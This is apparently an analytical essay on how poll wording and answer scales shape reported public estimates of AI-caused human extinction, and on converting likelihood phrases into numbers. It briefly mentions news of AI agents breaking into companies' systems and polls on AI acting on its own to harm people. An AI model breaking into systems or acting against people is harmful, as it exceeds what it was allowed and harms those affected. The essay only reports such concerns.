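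The form of the question probably explains more than either. The forecasters gave all their answers as a number of slopes out of 100. The survey also randomly assigned members of the public who use the forecasts to different forms of the question. Among those who answered in slopes out of 100, 54% put "likely" at 50 or fewer, almost the same as the forecasters' 53%. That share was only 18% among those who gave a percentage chance and 16% among those who rated their certainty from 0 to 100.

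The results also cast doubt on whether the forecasters share a professional convention for the word "likely". Their average was 48 out of 100, close to the average of 50 among members of the public who answered the same question, and their individual answers ranged from 8 to 64.

Asking about avalanches may still slightly lower the number people attach to "likely". Across all three forms of the question, the public's average for "likely" was 59%. Excluding the people who answered in slopes raises it to about 64%, which is eight points below the pooled average from health studies. For "very likely", the same calculation gives 83%, close to the pooled average of 84%. The figure of 10 forecasters out of 19 is therefore poor evidence for a large effect.

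### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

Affirmative phrases such as "a chance" point towards an event, while phrases such as "doubtful", "unlikely" and "not certain" point away from it. Psychologists call this the direction of a phrase. "There is a small chance of extinction" and "extinction is unlikely" can stand for the same probability but differ in direction.

Teigen and Brun (1999) showed in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* that a phrase's direction, meaning whether it points toward or away from the event happening, can affect advice. Participants were asked whether a friend with migraines should try a long and costly treatment. Some were told that doctors saw "some possibility" that it would help, and others that doctors thought it "quite uncertain" that it would. People attached similar numbers to the two phrases, but those who read "some possibility"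 were much more likely to recommend the treatment, so the phrase worked partly as a recommendation.

A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and finds this alarming may want to call it a small but real chance, but a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" has no such option. She can choose "unlikely", which is closer to her belief but sounds dismissive, or "somewhat likely", which expresses her concern but overstates her belief. Another voter who also puts the chance at 10%, but thinks concern about AI is overblown, can comfortably choose "unlikely".

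Ebert and colleagues propose a solution to a similar problem in avalanche forecasts. Forecasters could say that an avalanche is "very easy to trigger", which warns skiers without calling a 10% event likely. They could also say how much the danger has grown since the day before. Poll respondents who can only choose between likelihood words cannot separate the warning from the probability in this way.

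According to Teigen, speakers describing a bad outcome also feel pressure both to use mild language out of tact and to use strong language to warn people. The phrase "a risk" implies that the outcome is unwelcome, just as "a hope" implies that it is welcome. Someone who agrees that AI poses "a risk" to humanity may therefore be judging how bad the outcome would be as much as how probable it is.

A phrase can also show where the speaker's uncertainty comes from. "It is likely" suggests something about the world, such as a trend or a frequency, while "I am confident" describes the speaker's state of mind. Teigen reports that people give higher numbers with "I am" than with "it is". For example, they might say "I am 70% certain" that a runner will win a race but "it is 60% certain" that she will. Because there are no past human extinctions to count, a voter who says extinction is "likely" may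 be describing how confident she feels.

### What this could mean for extinction

No published study appears to have measured what number people have in mind when they call human extinction or an AI catastrophe "likely". The nearest evidence concerns hurricanes, avalanches and deadly side effects, which have all happened many times without killing most of humanity. The table is an extrapolation from that evidence to a poll respondent who calls extinction "likely". "Down" means that the probability she has in mind is probably lower than the usual average for that word.

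| Influence | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction has never happened | Down | People attached lower numbers to the same phrase for rarer events |
| Extinction feels remote even to someone who gives it a substantial probability | Up | People chose weaker words for a 30% malaria risk in Honolulu than in Calcutta |
| Extinction is extremely severe | Down | More presenters called a 10% chance "likely" for a hurricane than for snow |
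| The respondent wants to sound a warning | Down | "Unlikely" points away from the event |
| Listeners underrate how extreme a speaker's meaning is | Up | In two studies that Wallsten and Budescu cite, listeners' numbers were closer to 50% than speakers intended |

The table leaves out the experiments on how listeners respond to severity because their results conflict and politeness may explain some of them. The two experiments in which people chose words for a stated probability are most like a poll, but they suggest opposite changes to the number when an event is both severe and unprecedented.

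The influences that lower the number look somewhat stronger than those that raise it. In the malaria experiment, the typical change was from one kind of "unlikely" to another. In the weather experiment, some people even called a 10% chance "likely".

The size of any reduction is very uncertain. If extinction lowered the number behind "likely" by as much as avalanches seem to, the pooled average of 72% would become about 64%. If it lowered the number in the same proportion as the flu shot lowered the number behind "chance" compared with the sprained ankle, 72% would become about 33%. If the upward influences outweighed the downward ones, the number would be above 72%.

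If people start using "likely" differently, the average probability they mean by "unlikely" can also change. Suppose 60 of 100 voters put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40 put it at 20%. If all of them answer "unlikely", the average belief among those giving that answer is 8.6%. If half of the second group instead answer "likely" because extinction would be so terrible, the average falls to about 5.8% among those who answer "unlikely" and is 20% among those who answer "likely". Someone who converted the answers using the pooled averages of 18% for "unlikely" and 72% for "likely" would put the voters' mean estimate at 18% before the shift and about 29% after it, although nobody's belief had changed.

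## How poll wording and answer options shape replies about AI

The words a respondent chooses depend on the pollster's question as well as on the event. Polls about AI and catastrophe mostly ask one of four things: how likely an event is, how large a risk it is, how concerned people are about it, or whether they agree with a statement about it. Only the likelihood question asks directly for something a percentage could express.

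### Likelihood, size of risk, concern and agreement

The polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. One question asked how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". Of the respondents, 20% chose "very likely", 24% "somewhat likely", 13% "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all". Another 10% said AI was already more intelligent, and 19% weren't sure. A second question asked how likely it was that some AI systems would eventually become conscious, but its answer options used "definitely" and "probably". On this question, 9% said it definitely would happen, 24% said it probably would, 19% said it probably wouldn't and 14% said it definitely wouldn't. Another 7% said some systems were already conscious, and 27% weren't sure.

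The same belief can lead to quite different answers on the two scales. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance might call it "somewhat likely" on the first scale and say it "probably won't happen" on the second. Anyone converting an answer into a number therefore needs the full list of options as well as the phrase the respondent chose.

Questions about the size of a risk are harder to convert because "risk" can mean the probability of a bad event, its severity, or both. Extinction is so bad that one voter may call a 1% chance of it a "significant risk", while another keeps that phrase for something close to an even chance. Headlines can omit the size of the risk. Politico's poll counted everyone who saw at least a "moderate risk", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Other questions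 don't specify the harm, so the risks could include lost jobs and fake videos. For example, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans say AI risks are "very serious".

Questions about concern measure a feeling. YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are, "if at all", about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The options are "very concerned", "somewhat concerned", "not very concerned", "not at all concerned" and "not sure".

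Agreement questions ask people how far they agree with a statement. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the UK from 16 to 22 April 2026, with options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For the statement "I am afraid of AI", 14% strongly agreed and 27% somewhat agreed. If the statement had been that AI will wipe out humanity, a person might have "somewhat agreed" because she thought it 60% likely, or because she thought it 10% likely but sympathised with people who worry about it.

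People can agree with a statement and also with its apparent opposite. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The shares add up to 121%, so if the same people judged both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, since AI can have both kinds of outcome, but nobody could convert them into a probability of harm.

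Even more people agree when a statement uses "could." WIOD's news item *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. That November, only 43% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Many people evidently accept that AI could threaten humanity without being concerned that it will.

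A pollster could make answers to an agreement question easier to convert into numbers by putting a probability in the statement, for example "there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". The share who agree would then estimate the share of people who put the probability at 10% or more. This estimate might be too high if some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, but nobody would have to guess what number a phrase meant.

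### Two surveys in April 2023

Two American surveys in April 2023 asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and got very different answers. In YouGov's survey, 17% said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", a total of 44%. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

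The surveys differed in many ways besides their scales, so we can't conclude that a different scale halved the number of worried people or that YouGov exaggerated it.

| | YouGov | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 7–11 April | 14 or 21 April (the write-up gives both) |
| Respondents | 1,000 adult citizens from YouGov's own panel | 2,444 adults from Prolific, an online pool of research participants, who had passed attention checks |
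| Adjustment to match the population | Weighting | A statistical model that predicts answers from traits such as age, education and party |
| Event | AI ending the human race | AI causing human extinction |
| Time limit | None | 10 years and 50 years |
| Answer options | Included "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "impossible" | From "not at all likely" through "slightly", "moderately" and "highly likely" to something stronger |
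| Lowest answer counted in the total | "Somewhat likely" | "Moderately likely" |
| Other causes of extinction | Eight others, each rated for likelihood | A separate, later question about the most likely cause |
| Related questions | Began with the end of humanity from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years | Also covered a pause in AI research, regulation and daily worry about AI |
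| Total | 44% | 9% and 22% |

The time limit is the only difference whose effect the data can isolate. Rethink Priorities used the same scale and event for the 10-year and 50-year periods, so the rise from 9% to 22% shows how much the longer period mattered. If the same people answered both versions, seeing the two together may have enlarged the difference, because they would notice that more can happen in 50 years than in 10.

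Neither survey isolates the cause of the remaining gap, between 22% and 44%. The missing time limit could explain all of it. If a respondent thinks AI has a 0.3% chance of ending humanity in any given year, that comes to about 3% over 10 years, 14% over 50 years and 95% over 1,000 years. Without changing her mind, she could reasonably answer "not at all likely" for 10 years, "slightly likely" for 50 years and "very likely" when there is no limit.

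Americans' answers depend strongly on the period a question covers, as YouGov's figures for the end of humanity from any cause show. YouGov's respondents had also been thinking about periods of up to a million years just before the AI question, which may have encouraged them to take a long view. But AI researchers gave much the same answers with a 100-year limit as with none. If the public also thinks that AI will either destroy humanity this century or not at all, removing a 50-year limit would add less than the example suggests.

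Another pair of results weakly suggests that the scale isn't the main cause. Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, with no time limit, and 67% said at least "moderately likely". When YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 adults almost the same question in March 2025, 60% said that AI already was more intelligent or that this was at least "somewhat likely". Excluding the 17% who weren't sure raises that to about 72%. The two scales gave similar totals, although public opinion may have changed in the two years between the surveys. The scale could still matter more for extinction, because many more people give it a low probability, and the two sets of options differ most at the low end.

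Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their real views, since some might play down the danger to avoid seeming unhinged and others might exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. It asked people to guess what share of the population thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The average guess was about 18% and the median 13%, while 9% gave that answer themselves. The gap might mean that a few people understated their own view, but it might equally mean that people overestimate how worried others are. Rethink Priorities says it can't tell which from its data.

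### When the wording made little difference

YouGov used its April survey to test wording. Earlier that month, it had asked 20,810 adults the concern question after asking them about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. The pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this might have primed people to worry, so in the later survey YouGov dropped the question about human intelligence and asked the pause question after the one about extinction. It also added other causes of extinction, and asked the concern question only of people who hadn't called extinction by AI "impossible".

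Concern hardly changed between the two YouGov polls, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned in the first, and 18% and 28% in the second. YouGov changed several things at once, so some changes may have raised concern while others lowered it, but there is no sign that the original order inflated the answers.

YouGov also ran an experiment on the pause question, randomly giving each respondent one of three wordings. Support for a six-month pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics. With roughly 330 people per wording, differences of three or four points could easily be chance. The wording that cited only the technology leaders had produced 69% support in the poll a few days earlier, eight points more than in the experiment. That gap is larger than any between the three wordings,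 so sampling, timing or the surrounding questions can matter more than the text of a question.

These results are a useful check on The Argument's warning that a slight change of wording can transform a poll. But they cover only the question's wording, since YouGov didn't randomly vary the answer options.

### Answering by position on the scale

A respondent who has never thought of extinction as a percentage may treat the answer options as a scale from least to most worried and place herself on it, rather than compare her belief with the meaning of each phrase. If she considers herself about as worried as most people, she picks an option near the middle, whatever its wording.

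Converting verbal answers into numbers depends on whether people choose an option for its meaning or for its position on the scale. Suppose "quite likely" replaces "moderately likely" as the middle option. If people answer by meaning, some of them should move to a lower option. If they answer purely by position, the same number will choose the middle option as before, and an analyst who converts the new phrase will wrongly conclude that the public has become more worried. Randomly assigning people to scales with different words in the same positions would measure this directly, but neither survey did so.

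There is some indirect evidence on each side. In Rethink Priorities' survey, the most common answer about extinction was the lowest option, so respondents weren't simply gravitating to the middle. But the answers to an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo look more like those of people paying limited attention to the content. Android Central lists five of the poll's statements about AI's future, and between 53% and 64% of respondents called each one "somewhat or very likely". 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. If everyone rated both statements, at least 24% must have called both likely.

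These people may instead have answered carefully but used "somewhat likely" for probabilities below 50%. A person can consistently give 40% to each of two mutually exclusive outcomes, but not 70%. If so, the 53% who called the destruction of humanity "somewhat or very likely" include many who think it will probably not happen. Either explanation counts against converting "somewhat likely" to a value well above 50%.

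### Balanced scales and scales that start at "not at all"

A balanced scale has as many options on the unlikely side as on the likely side. YouGov's question about AI consciousness, for example, has two options for "will" and two for "won't". A one-sided scale, such as the one Rethink Priorities used, has one option for no likelihood and several for increasing likelihood.

The table shows how one careful person might answer on each scale at five levels of belief. The answers are invented, and other people's thresholds would differ.

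| Belief | Balanced scale | One-sided scale |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Definitely won't happen | Not at all likely |
| 3% | Probably won't happen | Not at all likely |
| 15% | Probably won't happen | Slightly likely |
| 40% | Probably won't happen | Moderately likely |
| 60% | Probably will happen | Highly likely |

An analyst can place one threshold on the balanced scale with some confidence. The boundary between "probably will" and "probably won't" should be near 50%, because people who say that something "probably will happen" should think it more likely than not. But every likelihood from 3% to 40% falls under one option, and many beliefs about extinction may be in that range. The one-sided scale divides the range more finely, but the ordinary meaning of its words doesn't tie any threshold to a number. "Moderately likely" could begin at 20% for one respondent and 45% for another.

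A one-sided scale also lets voters who are alarmed by a 10% chance of extinction, and don't want to sound dismissive, answer "slightly likely". In YouGov's survey, these voters may have settled for "somewhat likely", which could have raised the 44%, though we can't tell by how much.

A more serious problem with the one-sided scale is that its bottom option, "not at all likely", is a natural answer both for someone who puts extinction at one in a million and for someone who puts it at 3% and means that it almost certainly won't happen. The second probability is 30,000 times the first. In a world of about eight billion people, the first means 8,000 expected deaths and the second means 240 million.

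Collecting more answers on such a scale cannot distinguish the two beliefs. The published result could be 100% "not at all likely" whether every American held the first belief or every American held the second. Knowing the average interpretation of the phrase doesn't help either, because it would assign the same number to both populations. In Rethink Priorities' survey, most people chose either "not at all likely" or "slightly likely" for both periods, so the median respondent's belief is in the range where the scale is least informative. The AI researchers' median of 5% may well be in that range too.

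Adding an "impossible" option, as YouGov did, helps only a little in separating very low estimates of the risk. 10% of respondents chose it, presumably including most of those who would rule out extinction by AI entirely. However, someone who puts the chance at one in a million may be too careful to say "impossible", and would then choose the next option up, along with people who put it at 3%. To tell these beliefs apart, a pollster has to offer numbers, such as "less than 1 in 1,000".

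Asking people to choose the most likely cause of extinction shows how they rank the causes, but not how probable they think each one is. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 4% of Americans chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. When YouGov let people in several Western countries pick their top three causes, between 9% and 16% included robots or AI. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance would choose nuclear war, and so would someone who gives them 0.001% and 0.002%.

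### Why concern isn't a probability

In September 2026, after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, several pollsters asked Americans how worried they were about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% "not concerned at all". The question measured concern, so it would be a mistake to report that 73% of Americans expect AI to threaten human survival, or to convert "very concerned" into a high probability.

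In 2023, Rethink Priorities noted that respondents could have taken YouGov's concern question to be about how probable extinction was, how concerning it would be if it happened, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these. A mother who puts the chance at 1% could be very concerned because her children would die, while a man who puts it at 40% might be unconcerned because he expects it long after his own death.

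Specialists can also combine great concern with a fairly low probability. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a warning from Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He would presumably tell a pollster that he was "very concerned", and an analyst who converted that answer to 80% would greatly overstate his estimate.

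YouGov's April 2023 survey measured likelihood and concern separately. It found that 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%, so it was lower on likelihood but slightly higher on concern. People may find a divine ending less frightening, or see no point in worrying about something nobody can prevent.

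The same survey shows that concern is not a consistent measure of probability. Early on, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, with no cause mentioned. Later, 66% said so about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. But respondents may not have misjudged probability. They may have been more concerned about nuclear weapons because the phrase brings to mind something definite to fear, unlike "the end of the human race".

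People who express concern in a poll also needn't worry much in everyday life. Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried day to day about the negative effects of AI on their own lives and on society. Although this question covers far more than extinction, 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Worry was more closely linked to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting AI to cause extinction. When people are asked how concerned they are about extinction, their answers may therefore depend more on their general feelings about AI than on any estimate of how likely extinction is.

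Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than YouGov's results from the previous three years. For comparison, the table gives every answer from three YouGov polls, including *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

| Poll | Very concerned | Somewhat | Not very / not so | Not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% |
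| YouGov, March 2025 | 14% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 15% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38% | 35% | 14% | 11% | – |

Some of the increase may be real, since the summer's news came between the last two polls. But YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, and something can threaten humanity without ending it. Nearly a fifth of YouGov's respondents weren't sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its figure from 45% to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap.

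Other September polls covered different concerns. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that harm could be anything from one injury to extinction. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was 73%, the same as Quinnipiac's, but it was the share of people who worry that AI companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Someone could have that worry and still think human extinction is practically impossible.

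Concern questions are much better for tracking change, provided the pollster keeps the wording the same. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. That share had fallen to 36% by late 2024 (MarketingProfs) and was 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). With about 1,100 people in each poll, a six-point rise is only just larger than chance would readily produce, but the share was 45% in spring 2026, which suggests the rise was real.

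People can become more concerned about an AI catastrophe without thinking it more likely. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals may now think extinction is more likely. They may also have come to distrust AI companies or the government that is supposed to regulate them, which could raise their concern even if their estimate of the probability stayed the same.

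## Converting answers with a fixed table of words and numbers

The simplest way to turn answers to a likelihood question into a probability is with a conversion table. The analyst replaces each answer with a number from the table and takes the mean or the median. Suppose 30% of respondents answer "likely" and 70% answer "unlikely", and the table gives 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". The mean is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%. The median is 20%, because the middle respondent answered "unlikely".

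If a table converts "likely" to 70%, the mean is right as long as the people who answer "likely" hold beliefs that average 70%, even if their individual beliefs differ. That average changes with the mix of beliefs and the options offered, but a fixed table uses the same number every time. Its main advantage is that anyone can see which numbers the analyst used, replace them and redo the calculation.

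Analysts can take the table's numbers from official scales, from studies of how ordinary people interpret likelihood words, or from language models.

### What official scales tell authors to mean

Some organisations publish scales so that their report writers use likelihood words in the same way. American intelligence analysts follow the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has a scale for its assessments, and Defence Intelligence, part of the British Ministry of Defence, has its own. In 2015, Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the American and British intelligence scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* and found that the two differed on every phrase.

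Researchers can also build a scale into a survey. *Appendix B* is the questionnaire for a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Respondents were asked how likely various global risks were to happen within 10 years, and each answer option combined a phrase with a range of percentages. The table shows these ranges beside the official ones, with the British scale as it stood in 2015.

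| Phrase | US directive | UK Defence Intelligence | UN climate panel | GovAI survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Over 90% | Over 99% ("virtually certain") | – |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | Over 90% | Over 95% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | Over 66% | 80–95% |
| Somewhat likely | – | – | – | 60–80% |
| About even | 45–55% | – | 33–66% ("about as likely as not") | 40–60% |
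| Realistic possibility | – | 25–50% | – | – |
| Somewhat unlikely | – | – | – | 20–40% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | Under 33% | 5–20% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Under 10% ("highly unlikely") | Under 10% | Under 5% |

A 75% chance is "likely" under the US directive and on the climate panel's scale, "very likely" on the British scale and "somewhat likely" in GovAI's survey. The scale an analyst chooses to convert a poll therefore substantially affects the result.

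Most tables give ranges, so the analyst also has to pick a number within each range. Analysts usually choose the midpoint, but the climate panel's ranges overlap, which makes the midpoint ambiguous. A 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" on its scale. The midpoint for "likely" is about 83% if the range runs from 66% to 100%, as the panel intends, and 78% if it stops where "very likely" begins. The British scale instead has gaps between its ranges, such as 85–90%, that no phrase covers.

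These scales are instructions to authors. An intelligence analyst who writes "likely" has agreed to use it for 55–80%, but a voter answering a poll has not, and has probably never seen the scale.

### Whether readers follow the official scales

Several experiments have found that most readers of official reports don't naturally understand likelihood words as the scales define them, which weakens the case for applying the scales to voters.

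Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from the climate panel's reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group could click a link to the official scale, and another saw the official range in brackets beside the phrase. People's interpretations were consistent with the scale 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports these results and adds that participants clicked the link only about one time in eight. So the 27% mostly reflects how people understand the words without help.

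Budescu and colleagues suggested that some people resisted the official meaning because of what they already believed about climate change. The overlapping ranges may have confused others. Wintle and colleagues avoided that problem by using the US directive, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 people, just over half of them Australian, and showed them sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

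Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats. Some saw only the words, some could click to open the full scale, some could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and some saw it in brackets. They then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = width of the part the two ranges share ÷ width from the lowest to the highest point of either range

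For example, a participant might take "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while the directive defines it as 5–20%. The ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is about 53%.

The average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% with only the words. The other two formats helped only a little. In a small pilot, only four of the 12 people who could have used the mouse feature noticed it.

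The average overlap of 32% somewhat understates how well people understood the words, because the measure penalises people for being more precise than the directive. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% is entirely within the official range of 55–80%, but her overlap is only 40%. The average therefore doesn't mean that only a third of people understood the words correctly.

Participants did worst on "unlikely". The directive reserves that word for 20–45%, but the averages from Kucharski's quiz and from the health studies were 19% and 18%, which fall in the directive's range for "very unlikely". The British term "realistic possibility" has the opposite problem, since it officially means 25–50% but averaged 57% in the quiz. Using either official range to convert poll answers would give the word a meaning that the average member of the public doesn't share.

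The results for brackets suggest that many respondents to surveys like GovAI's will use the numbers if they are right beside the words. But some will still go by the words. In GovAI's survey, a respondent who thinks an event has a 70% chance should choose "somewhat likely", which covers 60–80%. If she ignores the numbers and chooses "likely", which most people take to mean about 70%, GovAI counts her answer as 87.5%.

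### Tables that come from ordinary usage

Ho and colleagues tried to improve on the climate panel's scale by basing the ranges on what people meant by the phrases. They used the lowest, highest and best estimates that about 340 Americans gave for each of the four phrases.

Their first method uses only the best estimates. For each phrase, they counted how many people gave each percentage, which produces a curve that peaks at the most common answer. The boundary between two neighbouring phrases is where their curves cross. If as many people gave 15% for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely", the boundary is 15%. The second method uses all three estimates to build a membership function for each person, which measures how well a phrase fits each probability. It then averages these functions across people and assigns each probability to the phrase with the highest average.

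| Phrase | Climate panel | Ho and colleagues, best estimates | Ho and colleagues, membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues tested the new ranges on answers from British and Australian participants who had read the climate panel's sentences. Among the British, 44% of best estimates fell within the first set of ranges and 50% within the second, compared with 27% for the official scale. The Australian figures were 41%, 45% and 25%. (The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages for the new ranges, 40% and 43%, but the conclusion is the same.) Although participants could consult the official scale as they read, their answers fit it less well than they fit the new ranges, which reflect how Americans used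 the words.

Ho and colleagues designed their ranges to capture as many people as possible, but even in the best result, half the answers fell outside the range. A better table can remove a bias in how analysts interpret a word, but people will still mean different things by that word.

The new ranges also depend on which phrases are in the set. "Likely" starts at 40% or 45% because the next phrase down is "unlikely", so the two divide the middle of the scale between them. If the set had included "about even chance", that phrase would have covered part of the middle. The meaning of a poll answer depends on the other options in the same way, which is a reason to prefer a table built for the poll's own options, but most polls about AI have no such table.

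### The thin evidence for "somewhat likely"

A recent compilation does include the "somewhat" phrases. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected average human values for 115 expressions from earlier studies. They put "very likely" at 85%, "somewhat likely" at 59%, "somewhat unlikely" at 31% and "very unlikely" at 12%. Many polls use exactly these four phrases, so the values are convenient for pollsters.

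The two "somewhat" values almost certainly come from a single 1967 experiment by Lichtenstein and Newman, which had 188 participants, all men. Duan and colleagues don't say which study supplied each value, but they report 187 ratings for "somewhat likely" and 186 for "somewhat unlikely". The other expressions with 180 to 188 ratings look like part of the same list. By contrast, "very likely" has 1,079 ratings and "very unlikely" has 1,304.

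The best available number for "somewhat likely", one of the most common answers in AI polls, is 59%, which is based on what fewer than 200 men thought the phrase meant almost sixty years ago. It may still be about right, since the averages for other likelihood words have stayed similar over the decades. But GovAI counts "somewhat likely" as 70%, and the evidence doesn't show which number is closer to what voters mean. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 27% called extinction by AI "somewhat likely", so using 70% instead of 59% would raise the mean for all respondents by three percentage points.

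Combining studies also creates oddities in the compiled table. "Likely" is at 66%, below "rather likely" at 69% and "quite likely" at 72%. People who heard all three phrases together probably wouldn't rank them that way. "Impossible" is at 0%, but "not possible" is at 10%. The combined studies used different participants and different answer formats, including a scale from 1 to 7 that Duan and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 100%. Small differences between phrases in the table may therefore come from differences between studies.

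### Asking a language model for the number

A language model will give a number for any phrase, including "moderate risk" and others that researchers have neglected. For common words, its numbers are fairly close to the ones people give. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a percentage for each of 11 phrases, and compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did. They also matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

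For the remaining phrases, the models generally gave higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Petridis and colleagues also found a larger gap for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but they consider this result only suggestive.

Part of the gap may come from the human averages that Petridis and colleagues chose. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96% for the models and 85% in the 1990 data. The totals were 92% in Kucharski's quiz and 90% in the pooled health studies, so the models look closer to people on this measure when compared with newer data. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's usage may have changed since 1990.

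Another test measured how consistently each model used words. Each model received a percentage, gave a word that described it, and was then asked separately what percentage that word meant. The best model, GPT-5.5, was off from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four models, all small, were off by more than 25 points, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but occasionally produced nonsense. One model gave "almost certain" a 1% probability because it was estimating how likely anybody was to type the text of the question.

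For polls about AI catastrophe, a more serious problem is that a model's own estimate of the risk may affect the number it gives. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belem and colleagues in which models gave a likelihood phrase a higher number when they treated the statement it described as true. This bias was much larger in models than in people. If an analyst asks a model what "AI is likely to cause human extinction" means as a percentage, the answer may partly reflect the model's own estimate of that risk.

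Duan and colleagues report much stranger numbers for the model GPT-4o, including 36% for "very likely" and 0% for "likely". They had GPT-4o answer science questions using likelihood phrases, then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers would best predict which answers were correct. The figures therefore don't show how GPT-4o interprets the words. They may help someone decide how far to trust GPT-4o when it says "likely", but they have no bearing on what a voter means by the word.

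I would therefore be wary of using language models for the phrases where they seem most useful. Petridis and colleagues tested no phrases with "somewhat" or "risk", and there is no human average for "moderate risk" to check a model's number against. The models did worst on "possible", a word that people also disagree about.

### Working through the Politico poll

Public First's poll for Politico shows how much the choice of table can matter. In the poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none, and 15% didn't know. These figures appear in reports by the South Korean broadcaster SBS (*미국인 63%는 AI가 인류 멸망시킬 가능성 우려*) and the Russian news agency Interfax (*Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*).

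News outlets paraphrase the question differently, which affects the conversion. In The Blaze's version, the 17% who gave the top answer believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", which is a statement about probability. The Politico summary that Common Dreams quotes uses only "could". The calculations below assume The Blaze's version is right.

None of the official scales includes "significant risk", "moderate risk" or "very small risk", so the analyst has to supply the numbers. The table shows two invented sets of values. The higher values apply if people use these phrases much like ordinary likelihood words. The lower values apply if people call even a small chance of extinction a significant risk because extinction would be so terrible.

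| Answer | Share of adults | Higher values | Lower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 30% | 5% |
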